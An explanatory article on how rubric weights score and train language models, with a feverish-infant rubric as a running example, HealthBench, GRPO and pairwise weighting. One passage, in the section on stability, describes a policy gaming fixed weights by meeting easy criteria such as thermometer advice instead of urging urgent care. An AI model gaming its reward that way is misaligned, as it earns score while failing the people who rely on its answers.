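# Stability of Rubric Weights in Training and Evaluating Language Models

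## What rubric weights are and what they are expected to do

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. Developers of language models now use rubrics to split the quality of an answer into criteria that a grader can check one by one. A rubric weight is a number that sets how much a criterion should count towards the total score. Developers use this total to compare models and as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, receives a score for each and shifts towards the answers that scored higher. Changing the weights can therefore alter how models rank or what a model learns to do.

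Rubrics differ in how finely they divide an assessment. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Written weights become relevant when there are several scores to combine.

### A rubric for a feverish infant

A parent writes to a chatbot that a two-month-old has a fever. At that age a fever calls for urgent medical assessment. Someone writes this rubric for the chatbot's answer:

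| | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A | Says clearly to seek urgent care now | 5 |
| B | Uses or asks for the temperature | 3 |
| C | Advises on fluids | 2 |
| D | Explains how to take a temperature | 2 |

The points are the assigned weights. A judge, itself a language model, reads the answer beside each criterion and returns a verdict: 1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0 if it does not. The usual way to combine the verdicts is additive aggregation, which multiplies each verdict $v_j$ by its weight $w_j$, adds up the products and divides by the points available:

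$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general form of a rubric reward as the same weighted sum without the division. The division makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or points.

An answer that only tells the parent to go to the emergency department at once meets only A and scores 5/12, or 0.42. An answer that asks for the temperature, explains how to take it and advises on fluids, but never mentions a doctor, meets B, C and D and scores 7/12, or 0.58. The second answer scores higher even though urgent care has the most points of any criterion, because the other three are worth more combined. A would need at least 8 points to outweigh them.

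### Negative points

Many rubrics also list things that an answer should not do. Suppose the fever rubric gains a fifth line, E, "says that the fever can wait until tomorrow", worth −8 points. Such a line can be included in the score in at least three ways, and −8 means something different in each.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark described below, subtracts the penalty in the numerator and leaves it out of the denominator. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a single HealthBench answer can score below zero, and only the average over all conversations is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. A comparison method in *RuACT* (2026) instead flips the verdict on a negative criterion, so an answer earns 8 points for avoiding the error, and those 8 points are added to the denominator. *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on cancer of the nasopharynx,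 deducts two points for a major error and one for a minor error from a possible ten, and no item can score below zero.

| Answer meets | Penalty in numerator only | Verdict flipped | Floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| B, C, D and E | −0.08 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

The same −8 weight lowers the score by 0.67, 0.40 or 0.58 of the scale. With the floor, dangerous advice gets the same score as an empty answer, and further errors do not lower it.

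Even descriptions of a single benchmark can differ on when to clip scores. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses the related HealthBench Professional, also clips only the final mean. The pseudocode for HealthBench in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) instead clips each answer's score. Two answers scoring −0.5 and 0.5 average 0 if only the mean is clipped and 0.25 if each score is clipped first.

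### HealthBench

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, is one of two sources of current practice. It holds 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own rubric. A group of 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 distinct criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. The conversations fall under seven themes, such as emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty, and each criterion is tagged with the quality it tests: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication or instruction following.

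Ravichandran and colleagues, who tested their own company's clinical assistant on the benchmark, give an example of how the points combine. A clinician describes a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop and whose blood pressure is dropping. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for fluid resuscitation and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and it deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose of clotting factor and did not tell the clinician to call for help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, or −0.12. Leaving out the call for help lowered the score by 20 points, because the assistant missed the award and also received the penalty, although no single criterion is worth more than 10.

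HealthBench also has a set of 34 criteria on which physicians reached a consensus, and 3,671 of the conversations have at least one of them. To check the judge, GPT-4.1, its verdicts on these criteria were compared with 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, typically two per case. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with a macro F1 of 0.709 (F1 combines a classifier's precision and recall, and the macro version averages it over "met" and "not met"). *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the physicians' verdicts and found that they split in 22.5% of cases overall and in 25.8% for criteria on emergency referrals, the same kind as criterion A in the fever rubric.

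All of these labels record only whether an answer met a criterion, so they cannot show whether the criterion deserved its points. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark with rubrics derived from clinical guidelines, objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria "without a transparent rationale" for ranking one element above another. Although this objection comes from a competitor, the check of verdicts does not answer it.

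### From benchmark to reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned rubrics of this type into a training signal. The team assembled about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many science prompts. For each prompt, a language model with access to a reference answer wrote a rubric, 7.5 criteria long on average, and labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. For additive aggregation, which they call explicit, the team assigned these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 by hand. They phrased pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake.

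The language model also proposed numerical weights for the same rubrics, and these differ from the hand-set weights mainly for pitfalls. The model was instructed to give essential criteria 5 points, important ones 3 or 4, optional ones 1 or 2, and pitfalls −1 or −2. Relative to an essential criterion, the hand-set weights for important and optional criteria fall in the middle of the model's ranges. But a pitfall weighs nine tenths as much as an essential criterion under the hand-set weights, and only one fifth to two fifths as much under the model's.

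Gunjal and colleagues compared additive and implicit aggregation. In the implicit variant, the judge receives the whole rubric, including its labels, and returns one rating from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, but the judge still applies a kind of weighting. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) informally models such a judge as giving each criterion an unstated share of the verdict, with the shares adding up to one. If a judge gave the "emergency department now" answer an 8 and the answer with B, C and D a 4, its ratings would be the only evidence that it weighted A above the other three together.

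The model being trained was Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Other runs used rewards without a prompt-specific rubric: a bare rating from 1 to 10, a rating against a reference answer, and four generic criteria with equal weights. The best variant beat the bare rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues write that fixed weighted sums "offer more control but can be brittle", that explicit weights are hard to tune but easier to interpret, and that later work might learn the weights or vary them during training. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights, because the additive judge answered a series of yes-or-no questions while the implicit judge gave one grade out of ten.

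One of their ablations comes closer to the point. The team trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All criteria, with labels | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without importance labels | 38.8% |
| No pitfall criteria | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Cutting the rubric down to its essential criteria lowered the score by 2.3 points. Removing only the pitfalls left the score unchanged, and removing the statement of importance raised it by 1.6 points, though that gain may well be noise because each setting has a single score with no error bar. Removing the training weights therefore did not lower the score, even though the test still used the physicians' points as evaluation weights.

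In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained models without graded weights. They condensed HealthBench criteria into 29 reusable ones and selected those relevant to each prompt. They then scored each response by adding 1 for each good feature, subtracting 1 for each bad one, and dividing the total by the number of criteria selected. Their models performed competitively with models trained on the physicians' own rubrics. Equal weighting is still a choice of weights, and in the fever case it gives the "emergency department now" answer 0.25 and the other answer 0.75.

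### How a score becomes a lesson

Gunjal and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It is the most common training method in Shan and Shao's table of rubric-guided systems, with eight of the 19 entries. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a form of PPO that needs fewer computing resources. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and that network is often as large as the model being trained. GRPO instead estimates the expected reward from a group of answers to the same prompt.

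The procedure runs as follows. The policy samples a group of answers, called rollouts, to one prompt: 16 in *Rubrics as Rewards*, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. The judge and the rubric give each rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation to obtain the rollout's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token in the rollout receives this advantage. The update makes tokens more likely if their rollout has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model.

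Four rollouts for the fever prompt show the effect of the weights. The last column repeats the calculation with A worth 9 points instead of 5.

| Rollout meets | Score (A = 5) | Advantage (A = 5) | Advantage (A = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.42 | −0.52 | +0.05 |
| B, C, D | 0.58 | +0.07 | −0.37 |
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | +1.57 | +1.54 |
| B only | 0.25 | −1.12 | −1.22 |

With the original weights, training discourages the answer that sends the parent to hospital and slightly encourages the one that does not. Raising A's weight to 9 reverses both effects but hardly changes the effect on the complete answer.

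An advantage can be broken down by criterion. Let $p_j$ be the fraction of the group that meets criterion $j$. Before division by the standard deviation, the criterion contributes $w_j(v_{ij} - p_j)$ points to rollout $i$, divided by the total points available. Half the group meets A, so the rollout with A only gains 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 points from it. It loses 2.25 points on B, which three of the four rollouts meet, and one point each on C and D, which leaves it 1.75 points below the mean. *CompoWorld* (2026) shows that the gradient at the start of an update is likewise a weighted sum of one signal per criterion, with all the signals sharing a single standard deviation. Changing one weight therefore also changes that standard deviation, and with it the contribution of every other criterion.

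Doubling all the weights or adding a constant to every score in the group does not change the result of this calculation. The two unfloored treatments of negative points therefore have the same effect on training, since for any one prompt their scores differ only by a constant and a scale factor. These equivalences are approximate in the version in *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which adds a small constant to the denominator. Flooring at zero does alter training, because it erases differences between bad answers. A group whose rollouts all score the same yields no gradient, however high the score, as *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out.

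### One number, three jobs

The weight of 5 on criterion A has to serve three purposes. It records the rubric writer's opinion that urgent care matters more than advice on fluids. It sets how many points separate an answer that meets A from one that does not. In training, it also scales how strongly each update pushes the model towards meeting A.

A criterion's importance can differ from its effect on the ranking and from its value as a predictor. Physicians may consider a criterion the most important in the rubric, but if nearly every answer from every model already meets it, it will hardly affect the ranking. A criterion's effective weight is the share of the differences between total scores that it produces, and the assigned weight alone does not determine it. Weights that reflect importance well may also predict outcomes poorly. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on coding agents,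 starts from weights that a teacher model assigned and warns that they can overemphasize secondary behaviour because nobody fitted them to results. It keeps the text of the criteria and searches for the weights under which the rubric ranks unfinished attempts in the order of their final outcomes. A criterion may receive a large weight in that search because it predicts success, regardless of how important anyone considers it.

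During training, fixed weights continue to reward the policy in full for criteria it already meets reliably and put no additional pressure on the ones it still fails, as *MetaRubric* (2026) observes. Once the policy reliably recommends urgent care (A), a trainer might want to move weight to the temperature criterion (B) without believing that temperature has become more important. *MetaRubric* holds that reweighting "should change emphasis, not what the rubric values". It gives each criterion a base weight according to its severity, from nice-to-have up to contraindication, and a multiplier that rises for groups of criteria on which the policy still fails. The adjustments average out to zero, so the overall scale stays the same.

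### What it would mean for weights to be stable

The first question about a set of weights is whether someone setting them again would choose the same values. A second paediatrician might give A 8 points where the first gave 5, which would reverse the ranking of the two fever answers, with scores of 8/15 and 7/15. *Rubrics as Rewards* shows this kind of difference within a single project, in its uneven treatment of pitfalls.

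The same weights may also have a different effect under another judge. If one judge accepts "see a doctor today" as urgent care and another does not, criterion A is worth 5 points under both, but they award those points to different answers. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with four judges of different sizes, using implicit aggregation. On synthetic medical data, they report judge accuracy of 25.0% to 27.9%, against 22.0% to 25.4% for ratings without a rubric. They interpret this as greater consistency across judges, but the range narrowed only from 3.4 percentage points to 2.9, and the clearer gain is in accuracy itself. These runs used no explicit weights, so they don't show how a fixed set of weights would perform under different judges.

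Weights that work for one task or model may not work for another. Giving five points for recommending urgent care makes sense if the patient is a feverish two-month-old, but would reward false alarms if the patient is a ten-year-old with a mild fever. Yet tailoring the weights to each task does not always improve results. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, compared weights that the judge generated for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. Across three models, the fixed set scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety, and usefulness differed by at most one point in either direction. Such small differences might mean that the fixed weights transfer well, or that the weights had little effect.

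Finally, weights have to keep rewarding good answers when a policy is trained against them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that if each criterion has a fixed weight, the policy can raise its score by meeting easy criteria instead of the one that matters. In the fever case, it could learn to recite advice on thermometers and fluids. Changing the weights during training does not always fix this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested a method that shifts weight towards the criteria whose verdicts vary most between rollouts. On prompts unlike the training data, the run with this method ended at 27.0%, the lowest score of any run, including the unmodified one. Its best checkpoint had reached 31.0%, about level with the unmodified run's 31.2%, but its score fell as training continued.

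## How to set the weights

### Equal weights

The easiest method is to give every criterion the same weight, so that the score is the share of criteria met and nobody has to justify a particular weight. But the rubric's author still sets the weights by deciding how finely to divide the criteria. Splitting C in the fever rubric into "advises frequent feeds" and "lists the signs of dehydration" makes fluids count for twice as much as urgent care. Even without that split, half of an equally weighted score depends on the temperature, because B and D both concern it.

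*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026, a different team from that of *Health-SCORE*) illustrates both weaknesses. In one example, an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France scores lower than a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing. In another, three criteria describe the same recommendation in different words, so an answer that makes the recommendation earns credit three times and outscores a more informative one.

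### Labels and points from people

Sorting the criteria into a few levels of importance, as Gunjal and colleagues did with Essential, Important and Optional, takes a little more effort. People find it easier to discuss whether a criterion is essential than whether it deserves 0.7. Someone still has to turn the labels into numbers, and those numbers determine how much meeting some criteria can compensate for missing others. With the values of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 from *Rubrics as Rewards*, two important criteria or four optional ones outweigh an essential one. If A is essential, B important and C and D optional, A is worth 1.0 and the other three are worth 1.3 together, so the answer that never mentions a doctor still scores higher.

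Experts can also set the weights directly. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma and gave each criterion one of six weights. A second expert reviewed every rubric and could change it, and the research team then checked it.

| Weight | Meaning | Share of criteria |
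|---|---|---|
| +3 | Critically important | 32.8% |
| +2 | Important | 45.9% |
| +1 | Slightly important | 12.6% |
| −1 | Slightly detrimental | 0.7% |
| −2 | Detrimental | 2.4% |
| −3 | Critically detrimental | 5.5% |

Almost four fifths of the criteria carry +2 or +3, so most of the weights in a rubric differ by a factor of 1.5 at most. The rubrics are also long, averaging 23 criteria, so a "critically important" criterion is worth only about 6% of a typical score. ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research, uses a scale from 1 for details to 3 for core findings, and it assigns the top weight less often. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that 14% of ResearcherBench's 931 criteria have a weight of 3, 51% a weight of 2 and 35% a weight of 1.

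*MOREBENCH* describes its score as 100 for an answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 for the reverse. Flipping the verdicts on negative criteria, as in the previous section, gives the same range. But the printed formula multiplies each weight by its own sign, which makes every weight positive, so anyone who copies it has to flip those verdicts first.

*MOREBENCH* also checked whether its rubrics favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote strong reasoning for one conclusion and a second group did the same for the other. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, with no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence for the rubrics as a whole but little evidence about the weights, because the same criteria with equal weights might also have passed the test.

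### Numbers from a language model

Experts are expensive, and a training set may need thousands of rubrics. A trainer can instead show a language model the prompt and all the criteria and ask for a weight for each one, which takes one call per rubric. This method assumes that the model can compare all the criteria at once and express their relative importance on a consistent numerical scale.

Yang and colleagues tested this assumption on six benchmarks. Each test item is a prompt with two answers and a label for the better one. A weighting method gets the item right if the better answer receives the higher score, and a tie earns half credit. The team removed any weights that came with the rubrics and gave every method the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights differed. GPT-4.1 produced the weights and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite was the judge. The column for labels shows results for the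 weighting step of *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the last column shows results for a method based on pairwise comparison, described below.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Numbers requested directly | Importance labels | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
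| RM-Bench, chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.816 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.746 | 0.762 |

Asking directly for numeric weights gained only 0.2 percentage points on average over equal weights, and did worse than equal weights on two of the six benchmarks. Asking for coarse labels gained 1.5 points on average and beat the direct numbers on five benchmarks. Averaging the numbers from repeated requests also gained 1.5 points. The direct numbers therefore seem to do poorly at least partly because a single set is noisy, and both coarse labels and averaging reduce that noise.

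### Pairwise comparison

One can ask which of two criteria matters more instead of asking for numbers. Yang and colleagues built Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW) on such comparisons. Its mathematics comes from Thomas Saaty's 1977 work on setting priorities.

For every pair of criteria, a language model (the weighting model) reads the prompt and the whole rubric and chooses which of the two should carry more weight, or neither. The instructions define a criterion's importance as the credit an answer should lose for failing it. They rank explicit requirements of the prompt above general quality, and specific criteria above duplicates and vague umbrella criteria. The model's input does not include the candidate answers.

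Language models tend to be sensitive to the order in which they read two options, so ICW puts each pair to the model twice, once in each order. A criterion wins only if both replies favour it. The results fill a comparison matrix, in which the entry $a_{ij}$ records how criterion $i$ compares with criterion $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if both replies favour } i \\ 1/\alpha & \text{if both replies favour } j \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

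The ratio $\alpha$ is a fixed number greater than 1. It is the same for every pair because the model's output shows only which criterion matters more, not by how much.

Take criteria A, B and C of the fever rubric, and suppose that the model ranks A above B, A above C and B above C. With a ratio of 2, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

These entries cannot all be exact ratios of weights. If A should have twice the weight of B, and B twice the weight of C, then A should have four times the weight of C, but the matrix entry comparing A with C is 2. ICW resolves such conflicts by using the principal eigenvector, a set of positive weights that the matrix multiplies by a single number, its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$. In this example, the weights are about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and the eigenvalue is about 3.05. For the first row,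 0.49 + 2 × 0.31 + 2 × 0.20 is about 1.51, which is about 3.05 times 0.49. A therefore has 1.6 times the weight of B and 2.5 times the weight of C.

If all the comparisons fitted together exactly, the largest eigenvalue would equal the number of criteria, $K$. Any conflict makes it larger. Saaty's consistency ratio turns the excess into a measure that one can roughly compare between rubrics of different lengths:

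$$\text{CR} = \frac{(\lambda_{\max} - K)/(K-1)}{\text{RI}_K}$$

The divisor $\text{RI}_K$ is the average value of the numerator for random matrices of the same size, which is 0.58 for three criteria in Saaty's table. The example has a consistency ratio of about 0.05. If the model had instead ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, the eigenvalue would be 3.5, the consistency ratio 0.43 and each weight one third, because no set of weights can satisfy a circular ranking.

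If the consistency ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the weighting model compares every pair again in both orders. This time it is also shown the earlier judgments and the reasons for them, warned that they may be wrong, and told not to invent a preference just to remove a conflict. The new matrix replaces the old one only if its consistency ratio is lower. Yang and colleagues allowed one such round.

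The consistency ratio has two limitations as a test of the weights. First, it partly depends on the choice of $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 4 instead of 2, the orderly ranking of A, B and C has a consistency ratio of 0.19, well above the customary limit of 0.1 in Saaty's method. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that orderly judgments can look inconsistent, and they prove that the eigenvector still keeps the criteria in the right order. Second, a low ratio doesn't show that the model judged any criterion more important than another. If the model answers "neither" for every pair, the consistency ratio is zero and ICW returns equal weights.

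The choice of $\alpha$ also matters for the fever rubric as a whole. Suppose the model ranks A first, B second, and C and D tied for last.

| Ratio $\alpha$ | A | B | C | D | "Emergency department now" answer | Answer with B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

With a ratio of 2, the method almost reproduces the assigned weights of 5, 3, 2 and 2, and the answer without a doctor wins again. With a ratio of 4, the other answer wins, even though the model's judgments are the same in both rows. Pairwise comparison can establish the order of the criteria, but whoever picks $\alpha$ decides whether the most important criterion outweighs the rest combined.

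Each round takes $K(K-1)$ calls, or 12 for the fever rubric and 506 for a rubric with 23 criteria. On the six benchmarks, GPT-4.1 used between 40,000 and 186,000 input tokens and up to 3,000 output tokens per prompt. The weights do not depend on the answers, so the trainer computes them once per prompt and can reuse them for every rollout.

### How much ICW gained

On all six benchmarks, ICW was the most accurate method tested. It beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The largest improvement Yang and colleagues report, 5.79%, is the 4.2-point lead expressed in relative terms. ICW's lead over the next-best method on each benchmark was 0.2 to 1.3 points. One of the strongest alternatives lowers the weight of criteria whose verdicts correlate, regardless of their importance.

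These leads need some caution because Yang and colleagues chose the ratio $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which would inflate the results if they chose them using the test items. They do report that every ratio they tried from 2 upwards beat the strongest rival on average over four benchmarks. This supports the comparison with equal weights, but it cannot show whether the 0.2-point leads on ResearchQA and on RewardBench's hard chat items would remain with one common setting.

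The ICW ablation supports comparing each pair separately. When GPT-4.1 compared all the pairs of a rubric in a single reply, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 0.783 to 0.758, slightly below equal weights. Removing the revision step lowered accuracy from 0.818 to 0.804 on the hard chat items but did not change it on JudgeBench. ICW still beat equal weights on every benchmark when any of four other models replaced GPT-4.1 as the weighting model.

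Yang and colleagues then used the weights to train three small Qwen models with GRPO on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote the rubrics. The table gives win rates in per cent against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length.

| Policy | Before training | Equal weights | Best other method | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 | 19.1 | 22.7 | 23.5 |
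| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.8 | 46.4 |

The weights made a considerable difference here. For the smallest model, equal weights raised the win rate by 2.4 points, while ICW raised it by 6.8. ICW also came first on the other two benchmarks, except that the smallest model scored 64.95 on BiGGen Bench with averaged direct numbers and 64.78 with ICW. But GPT-4.1 both set the ICW weights and judged the trained models on all three benchmarks, so some of the gain over equal weights may come from training the models towards the criteria GPT-4.1 weights heavily. The results would be more convincing if a different model or people judged the outputs.

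Yang and colleagues warn that a weighting model may lack the knowledge to rank criteria in specialised fields such as health care, and they suggest adding comparisons from experts. For the fever rubric, a paediatrician would have to judge only six pairs.

### Weights fitted to grades or preferences

If graders have already scored many answers, one can look for the weights that best reproduce their scores. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for RiceChem, a set of 1,240 student answers to four university chemistry questions. The data record which criteria each answer met and its total score, but not how many points each criterion was worth. For each question, the two researchers subtracted the graders' manual adjustments from the score and solved

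$$\text{score}_i - \text{adjustment}_i = \sum_j w_j v_{ij}$$

by least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error. Almost all the weights came out within a few hundredths of 1 or 2, as one would expect of a marking scheme in whole points. For three questions they explain at least 98.5% of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.985 or more).

For the third question, on hybrid orbitals, R² is only 0.542. Rao and Callison-Burch give two reasons: graders gave 13 students full marks without recording any criterion as met, and 51 of the 298 answers carry manual adjustments. The first reason is more persuasive, because the equation already removes the adjustments. It also explains why the weights for this question still came out at 1.00 and 2.00 despite the poor fit. An answer with no criterion recorded as met multiplies every weight by zero, so it adds to the error without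 changing the weights. A low R² therefore doesn't necessarily mean the weights are wrong, since bad records can also cause it.

This recovery worked because about 300 students had answered each question and the graders had used a fixed point scheme. It shows what the scheme was, but not whether it was sensible. It also requires many scored answers to the same rubric, so a collection like HealthBench, which has a separate rubric for each conversation, offers much less data to fit unless criteria recur across prompts.

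An author can set weights using preferences between answers instead of scores. If a paediatrician prefers the "emergency department now" answer to the one with B, C and D, then A must weigh more than the other three together. That judgment rules out the original weights, which a ranking of the criteria could not do. But a comparison helps determine a criterion's weight only if the answers differ on that criterion. If both answers in every pair recommend urgent care, the preferences cannot determine A's weight.

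Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI fitted weights in this way in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), an early example in language model training. They wrote short propositions about an answer, such as that it contains an apology or judges the user, and had a language model estimate whether each was true. They then fitted linear weights so that answers closer to the desired behaviour would score higher, and added the resulting score to the one from an ordinary reward model. *Before the Rollout Ends*, described in the previous section, similarly fits weights to the final outcomes of coding attempts. Such fitting can also be used to steer a model towards chosen behaviour, which is a separate use of weights.

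### The case for equal weights

Long before language models, psychologists had found that carefully chosen weights often improve predictions very little. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared weights fitted by regression with simpler ones, including equal weights, in tasks such as predicting how well graduate students would do. Equal weights often predicted new cases about as well as regression weights, and sometimes better. Regression fits chance patterns in the sample used to estimate the weights, especially if the sample is small, and equal weights avoid this problem because they are not estimated from data. Howard Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued mathematically that replacing regression weights with equal ones usually reduces accuracy only slightly.

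Their argument has conditions. A higher value on each variable has to mean a better outcome. The variables should be on a common scale, which Dawes achieved by standardising them. Equal weights lose the least accuracy when the variables correlate positively with one another and none is far more important than the rest. Both authors were concerned with prediction across many cases, where occasionally ranking two candidates in the wrong order does little damage.

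How much the weights matter in the fever rubric depends on how the verdicts correlate. If all four verdicts vary equally from answer to answer and are uncorrelated, the totals under weights of 5, 3, 2 and 2 have a correlation of 0.93 with the totals under equal weights. If every pair of verdicts has a correlation of 0.5, because good answers tend to be good at everything, the figure rises to 0.98. If every pair has a correlation of −0.2, because answers that do one thing tend to leave out another, it falls to 0.82. The two answers used as the example so far are an extreme case of this trade-off, since one meets only A and the other meets everything except A.

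This may help reconcile the classical results with those of Yang and colleagues. Several of their benchmarks consist of deliberately difficult pairs, in which the better answer is only subtly better or the worse one has misleading strengths. Two sets of weights can rank a broad range of answers almost identically and still disagree about such pairs. Rollouts from a policy in training also tend to resemble one another, so a high correlation over a broad sample may not hold within each group of rollouts.

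Other training experiments found small effects. In *RUBAS*, fixed weights slightly outperformed generated ones. The fixed weights were far from equal and differed between harmful, sensitive and benign requests. For harmful requests, safe use of tools had a weight of 3 and helpfulness 0, whereas for benign requests helpfulness had a weight of 3 and the three kinds of safety 0.5 each. The experiment therefore supports simple weights for each type of request, but it did not test equal weights. Removing part of the rubric had a much larger effect; without the response-safety part, the safety score fell by 12.0 points.

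Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, compared unequal weights with equal ones. They trained a model to write its own rubric before answering and rewarded it for meeting both that rubric and a reference rubric. Each rubric contained hard rules, such as a required format, and broader principles, such as completeness. When hard rules counted twice as much as principles, the model scored 65.61% on IFEval and 24.83% on IFBench, two tests of following instructions. With equal weights, it scored 64.70% and 24.49%. The difference is about five of IFEval's 541 prompts and one of IFBench's roughly 300. Yu and colleagues call the improvement marginal and conclude that these weights are not a dominant influence on training.

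A ratio of 2 to 1 between two broad classes is a mild departure from equal weights, and removing importance labels in *Rubrics as Rewards* did no harm either. The evidence so far suggests that equal weights are a reasonable starting point when the criteria are distinct, point in the right direction and matter about equally. Criterion A does not meet the last condition. An average over hundreds of ordinary prompts is a poor guide for a rubric with one criterion like it, so its author should test the weights directly.

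### Two checks before use

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose two checks that need neither a judge nor any answers. Both start with a panel whose members say independently whether each criterion is essential to the task. If $n$ of $N$ members say yes, the criterion's content validity ratio, a measure from personnel psychology, is

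$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

It runs from −1, if nobody considers the criterion essential, to 1, if everybody does. A criterion with a positive value counts as core.

The first check, ordering calibration, is the rank correlation between the sizes of the weights and these panel values. Suppose five paediatricians vote on the fever rubric, and all five consider A essential, three B, two D and one C. The panel values are 1, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, and their rank correlation with the weights is 0.95. It is slightly below 1 because C and D have the same weight but different votes. A negative correlation would mean that the rubric tends to give more points to criteria the panel considers less essential.

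Aich and colleagues applied this check to 60 rubrics that human experts had written for two benchmarks of practical tasks, GDPval and Terminal-Bench. Their "expert panel" consisted of five personas, such as a cardiologist or a compliance officer, that GPT-5.5 generated and played for each task. Twelve rubrics had no result because the panel gave every criterion the same value. The other 48 had an average correlation of only 0.195, and 10 of them had negative correlations. The paper describes these 10 as weighting their criteria backwards, but the results show only that human experts and one language model disagreed, not which was right. The five personas may also share the model's mistakes, so an author who wants to use this check on a medical rubric should ask clinicians who did not write it.

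Ordering calibration also does not account for how far apart the weights are. Raising A from 5 points to 8 reverses the ranking of the two fever answers but leaves the correlation at 0.95.

The second check, failure score retention, does respond to that change. It gives the score of an answer that fails one core criterion and does everything else right. If there are several core criteria, it takes the one whose failure costs least:

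$$\text{FSR} = \max_{i\ \text{core}} \left(1 - \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}\right)$$

If A is the only core criterion, the fever rubric retains 1 − 5/12, or 0.58, so an answer can omit the advice to seek urgent care and keep 58% of the credit. Raising A to 8 points lowers this value to 0.47. When a rubric has a single core criterion, a value below 0.5 means that criterion outweighs all the others together. If the panel also counts B as core, as in the vote above, the original rubric retains 0.75, because an answer that fails only B loses 3 of the 12 points.

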